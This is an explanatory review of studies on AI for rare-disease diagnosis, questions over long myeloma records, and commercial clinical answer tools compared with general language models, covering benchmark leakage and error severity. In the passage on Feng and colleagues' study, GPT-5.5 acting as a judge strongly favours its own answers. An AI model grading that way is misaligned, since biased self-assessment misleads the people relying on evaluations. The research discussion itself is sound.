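Most public test cases for rare diseases are short lists of findings that a curator has cleaned up. Patients whom several specialists have failed to diagnose usually have longer and more confusing histories. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tested a system called liteOdyssey on both kinds of case. On 1,243 public cases, it ranked the correct disease first 59.3% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the same language model on its own. On 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), a US programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after a standard workup, the figures were 20.4% and 16.7%.

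### A written procedure for diagnosis

liteOdyssey has no bank of solved cases and no specially trained model. An off-the-shelf model follows a written procedure and looks things up in PubMed and public genetic databases as it goes. It starts by guessing a family of diseases from the most distinctive findings. A tool then lists the genes whose known effects match the patient's findings. The model checks how well established each gene's link to a disease is and reads the disease descriptions in OMIM. If no candidate stands out, the procedure calls for another search, aimed at recently described diseases. Before it gives its five ranked diagnoses, the model has to compare its first choice with its second, which should help against the premature closure that doctors found so often in Deep-DxSearch's failures.

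The gene-matching tool weights each finding by one divided by the number of genes linked to it. Piezogenic papules, small bumps on the heels, have three linked genes, while seizures have more than 400, so a match on the papules counts over 130 times as much. BM25 similarly favours rare words, but its logarithm makes the effect much smaller. Common findings such as seizures and low muscle tone give the tool little basis for distinguishing between genes if a patient has no rarer ones.

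The procedure also has the model search for the findings alone, not just for its own hypothesis, because a search for a gene and a symptom will nearly always find some paper that connects them. This is a sensible precaution against the kind of mistake that led Kim and colleagues' software to search for parvovirus in a child with ehrlichiosis.

The researchers developed the procedure on 50 cases from LIRICAL, one of the public test sets. GPT-5.4 followed the current version on each case, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the step where the reasoning had gone wrong and proposed a change. A clinician accepted a change only if it made medical sense and did not worsen the results on the 50 cases. After 42 rounds, 17 sets of changes remained.

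### Where the gain on public cases came from

The 50 cases used in development account for little of the improvement. On the other 320 LIRICAL cases, liteOdyssey scored 57.5%, compared with 34.1% for the model alone. Most of the diseases in the full test did not appear during development.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in four versions, each with more help than the last. They counted an answer as correct only if its OMIM number matched exactly. The middle column covers diseases they could not link to an Orphanet entry, which they treat as a sign that a disease is recently described or poorly indexed.

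| Version | LIRICAL (370 cases) | Phenopacket Store, not linked to Orphanet (150 cases) | Phenopacket Store, wider sample (573 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| Better prompt, written by GPT-5.5 | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Better prompt and access to the sources | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Full liteOdyssey | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

Of the 150 patients with unlinked diseases, the model correctly diagnosed nine with the basic prompt, seven with the better prompt, 46 with the sources and 91 with the full system. The better prompt didn't help because instructions can't supply facts that the model never learned. Exact matching is a little harsh on the unaided model because it has to recall a catalogue number. A judge that accepted synonyms credited it with 16 cases instead of nine, but liteOdyssey's score was the same under both methods.

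The researchers conclude that the procedure produced the largest gain, which is true of the first two columns. In the third, access to the sources accounted for about 39 of the 46 points. The last step also replaces direct database queries with purpose-built tools when it adds the procedure, so some of its benefit may come from better search.

Results with smaller models also suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the sources and tools. Qwen3.6-35B, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, reached 57.2% on Phenopacket Store with the same procedure, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%. On LIRICAL, however, it reached only 40.3%, and it sometimes got stuck in loops without finishing.

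Retrieval occasionally made an answer worse. For one patient with Nijmegen breakage syndrome, GPT-5.4 identified the disease correctly on its own. With liteOdyssey, a literature search turned up a very similar disease, Cernunnos deficiency, and the model ranked that first, though it lowered its stated confidence to moderate.

### The same system on undiagnosed patients

UDN patients are a much harder test. The network eventually diagnosed all 515 after standard care had failed, and 411 of the 447 different diagnoses each occurred in only one patient. The researchers used 50 of these patients to add steps to liteOdyssey for atypical illnesses and for those that affect several organ systems. On the remaining 465, liteOdyssey ranked the correct disease first for 89 patients, and the model alone did so for 72.

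Physicians confirmed the improvement but found it modest. Two of them scored answers from both systems for 120 patients on a scale from 0 (nothing close) to 5 (the exact diagnosis), without knowing which system had written each answer. A third settled their disagreements. The table shows the results, weighted to represent all 515 patients.

| | Model alone | liteOdyssey |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.91 | 3.15 |
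| Exact diagnosis | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| Exact or very close | 35.0% | 41.1% |
| Nothing close | 15.9% | 12.7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score was 0.09 to 0.40. About five more patients in 100 would have had the exact diagnosis somewhere on their list. That could matter a great deal to someone who has been ill for years, but liteOdyssey's first suggestion was wrong for four out of five patients. The researchers did not measure how many unnecessary tests wrong suggestions might cause.

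Harder cases can't fully explain why the benefit of retrieval fell from 33 points on the public cases to 4 on the UDN cases. The model alone dropped by about 10 points between the two sets, while liteOdyssey dropped by 39.

GPT-5.4 ran the public cases, while GPT-5.3 ran the UDN cases on a secure server approved for patient data. The difference in models is probably a minor factor, since much smaller models gained a lot from the procedure on public cases. The patients' descriptions probably matter more. Curators have translated the public cases into the same standard terms that the databases use, whereas UDN patients often have incomplete descriptions and unusual combinations of findings. If a patient's illness doesn't match the textbook description, the gene-matching tool will rank the wrong genes highly.

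The public scores may also be too high because of leakage. The procedure tells the model to search PubMed for case reports that match the patient's most distinctive findings. If a test case came from a published report, as cases in such collections usually do, the best match could be the report on that same patient, with the diagnosis in its abstract. Nguyen and colleagues do not describe any step to prevent this.

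The curated databases could also leak answers. When a disease has only a few known patients, its list of typical findings may come largely from the people in the test set. The effect would be greatest for recently described diseases, where liteOdyssey gained most. UDN records are private, so a search is less likely to find the patient. The system logs every search, so the researchers could count how often the source paper came up and rerun those cases with it blocked. Until they do, nobody can tell how much of the 59.3% would carry over to new patients.

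### Questions about long records

For many patients with complex illnesses, the diagnosis is settled and the hard part is working out what has happened since. For example, doctors treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, with one drug combination after another over many years. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of answering questions about myeloma patients' records at a university hospital in Munich.

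They chose 100 patients, who typically had about 50 documents and 1,400 laboratory values each, and asked five questions about each one. The easiest questions needed a single fact, such as whether the patient had ever received dialysis. Others required piecing together events over time, such as the dates and doses of each cycle of a drug. The hardest required applying several criteria at once, for example to decide whether a patient qualified for CAR-T therapy, which uses the patient's own modified immune cells. Two oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist resolved disagreements. This left 469 questions with a usable reference answer.

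The same open model, gpt-oss-120b, answered the questions in each of these ways:

- **Simple retrieval** ran one embedding search of the record.
- **Iterative retrieval** split the question into several searches, combined keyword and embedding results, re-ranked them, and searched again if the evidence seemed insufficient.
- **Full context** skipped the search and gave the model the documents themselves, newest first, until its input was full.
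- **The agent** chose relevant instructions from a library of 41, planned its steps, and then searched reports and laboratory values in up to eight rounds.

The table shows how often the answers matched the experts', with partial credit for incomplete lists.

| Method | All questions | Single fact | Events over time | Several criteria | Typical time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 71.5% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 48.9% | 2 seconds |
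| Iterative retrieval | 75.4% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 55.4% | 7 seconds |
| Full context | 75.8% | 85.0% | 75.7% | 55.7% | 5 seconds |
| Agent | 79.6% | 86.2% | 79.5% | 65.1% | 21 seconds |

Without any of the record, the model scored 1.3%. A model can't learn an individual patient's history from its training, so it can't supply a fact that the search misses. In the earlier formula, m is therefore close to zero.

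The agent's advantage was concentrated in the hardest questions, where it beat full context by 9.4 points. Its advantage also seemed larger for the ten patients with the longest records, where it scored 75.3%, compared with 63.9% for iterative retrieval and 61.8% for full context, but ten patients are too few to give a reliable figure. "Full context" is also a misleading name for these cases. Each record ran to more than about 245,000 tokens, and gpt-oss-120b can take in only about 130,000, so at least the older half of each record was missing from the input. By the same estimate, about a third of the 100 records were too long to fit.

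### Was it the agent or its instructions?

Experiments by Moll and colleagues suggest that the agent's performance depends on its library of written instructions, a more specific explanation than the structured reasoning they credit. Removing the library lowered the agent's score on the hardest questions from 65.1% to 53.3%, slightly below the full-context score. Removing any one of the advance plan, the search filters, the structured memory or the built-in calculators changed the overall score by at most 0.4 points.

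The other three methods didn't receive those instructions, so the comparison can't show whether an agent is necessary. Ordinary retrieval with the same instructions might have done nearly as well. Some of the instructions also matched how the researchers built the reference answers. For instance, both the annotators and the agent were told to prefer the most recent document when two conflicted. A hospital would want that rule anyway, but it gives the agent an advantage on this test.

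The choice of model mattered as much as the method. When the researchers repeated the experiment with four other open models, the agent beat the best alternative by more than 5 points with two of them, but by only 0.3 points with Qwen3-Next-80B. With Gemma 4 31B, the agent scored 81.6% and iterative retrieval scored 82.4%. The latter was the highest score on the Munich questions, and it came from a fairly small model without the agent.

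A second test used 20 patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. The agent again came first, at 84.9%, but the other methods ranked in the opposite order from the first test, with simple retrieval at 79.2%, iterative retrieval at 77.9% and full context at 74.1%. The test had only 89 questions, so none of these differences is strong evidence that one method is more accurate than another.

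### Fewer errors, but worse ones

The senior haematologist examined all 115 answers from the agent's weakest run that differed from the reference. In 50 of them, the agent's answer was defensible or the reference was wrong. Another 57 were clear errors, and the remaining eight were partly correct answers or technical failures. The agent therefore made clear errors on 12.2% of all questions, close to the 13.6% on which the oncologists had genuinely disagreed.

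However, 33 of the agent's 57 errors could have changed a treatment decision (7.0% of all questions), compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements between oncologists (2.6%). Even this comparison favours the agent, because each disagreement involves two doctors. If only one of them was wrong each time, the average oncologist made such an error on about 1.3% of questions, not counting mistakes that both doctors made. The haematologist who classified the errors also knew that they came from the system, although a second oncologist who classified a sample without seeing the first ratings largely agreed.

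Serious errors were about as common on the simplest questions (14 of 200) as on the hardest (7 of 90). A doctor might double-check the agent's view on whether a patient qualifies for CAR-T therapy, but would be less likely to check its answer on whether the patient had ever received a particular drug.

Checking the citations would catch only some of these errors. Two reviewers examined 96 answers, of which 48 matched the reference and 48 differed. The cited documents fully supported all the matching answers, but also 26 of those that differed. Some of those 26 were probably correct or defensible. For others, the agent may have cited a real document but missed a later one that would have changed the answer. When an answer had no support at all, it was usually because the search had not returned the relevant document.

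### Commercial tools on doctors' questions

Many doctors already use commercial tools that answer clinical questions with references. Two of the best known are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, part of a long-established clinical reference. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) compared both tools with three general-purpose models on 1,000 test questions. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in June 2026, with newer models and 100 real questions from physicians.

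TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports scores on MedQA and on HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians on a 100-point scale.

| Tool | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
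| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On MedQA, OpenEvidence answered only three fewer questions correctly than Claude. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but three AI models graded those answers. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the journal's reviewers objected that general models may have learned these benchmarks' answers in training, which would raise their scores.

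The researchers added the 100 real questions in response. Twelve physicians took part, and three of them rated each answer for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety without knowing which tool had written it. The general models again did better, both on average and on most individual questions. The two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and asked the journal to retract the paper. The company said the researchers had requested access to its software to build a competing product, had been refused, and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that the sample of real questions was small and that nobody could reproduce the test, because the researchers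 had published only examples of the questions.

The contamination objection is a good one, but it applies to the two benchmarks, not to the 100 real questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who did not work on the study, told Spichak that doctors may prefer general models partly because they write more fluently. Blinding the raters doesn't remove that advantage.

### A second comparison with the opposite result

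In the same month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty, using 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence.

The main measure was the share of comparisons a tool won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, source quality and ease of checking.

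None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped design the data collection, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. The questions came from its own users, who presumably ask it the kinds of questions it handles well. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who did not.

The physicians also seem to have rated accuracy by impression rather than by checking the answers. The typical physician took about two minutes to read two answers and rate them on five qualities. Longer answers tended to score higher for accuracy and completeness, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer. In the main analysis, the physicians saw no citations and could judge sources only from what the text mentioned, yet OpenEvidence's biggest lead was for source quality (+38.8). This is less of a worry because the results were similar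 for the physicians who did see citations. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking.

The two studies' results may conflict because AI models graded the answers in one, while specialists compared pairs of answers in the other. OpenEvidence may also have changed its product between the tests. Newer general models can't be the whole explanation, because the results also conflict for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appeared in both studies. The source of the questions can't be either. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, physicians still preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy, by 14.1 points, although it had trailed every general model on that benchmark in the other study.

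Feng and colleagues asked language models to judge the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best tool but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the models' judgments did not help.

Neither study shows whether retrieval helped. The makers of the clinical tools do not publish their underlying models, training methods or system designs. AusDoc describes the two tools as drawing only on clinical sources, while Spichak describes OpenEvidence as a model trained on medical literature. A tool with excellent search and an older model could score lower than a newer model with no search. Only the companies could isolate the effect of retrieval by repeating the same questions with it switched off.

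### Subspecialist questions

Real questions from doctors are not necessarily difficult. Feng and colleagues' 620 questions cover 30 specialties, or about 20 each, which is too few to show how a tool performs in any one specialty, let alone on rare cases within it.

*Battle of the Bots* reports a test of 15 AI tools on 126 questions from one narrow field, bone and joint infections. The questions were based on international guidelines. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot did best, with ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind, but OpenEvidence was significantly better than only five of the other tools.

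The questions that nearly every tool got wrong often concerned recommendations that had little evidence behind them or that standard summaries do not emphasise. One question was about risk factors for infection after a fracture. The guideline lists smoking, which its experts agreed on unanimously despite weak evidence. Most of the tools chose more familiar risks, such as diabetes or kidney disease. Answering correctly required finding one particular line in a specialist guideline, but the tools could easily produce a plausible general answer without it.

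### What a prospective trial would have to measure

All of these studies compared answers with a reference or asked doctors to rate them. A prospective trial would follow clinicians using a tool and record what happened to their patients. Only two of the 157 studies in the scoping review described earlier included a prospective clinical study. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, thinks evidence of better outcomes may be too much to ask of a reference tool. He uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

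Rodman's distinction suggests two trials. For simple lookups, a trial could measure whether doctors find the right answer faster and whether they notice when the tool is wrong. For difficult cases, a trial would need to record decisions and their consequences, including the tests and treatments that a wrong suggestion leads to. In both trials, one group should use the same model with retrieval switched off. Otherwise the trial would repeat the main weakness of the commercial comparisons.

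Such a trial would be very hard to run for patients like those in the UDN. In the physicians' ratings, liteOdyssey raised the share of patients with an exact diagnosis on their list from 26.6% to 31.8%. Researchers would need about 1,200 patients in each of two randomly assigned groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The whole UDN test had 515 patients, drawn from 15 sites.
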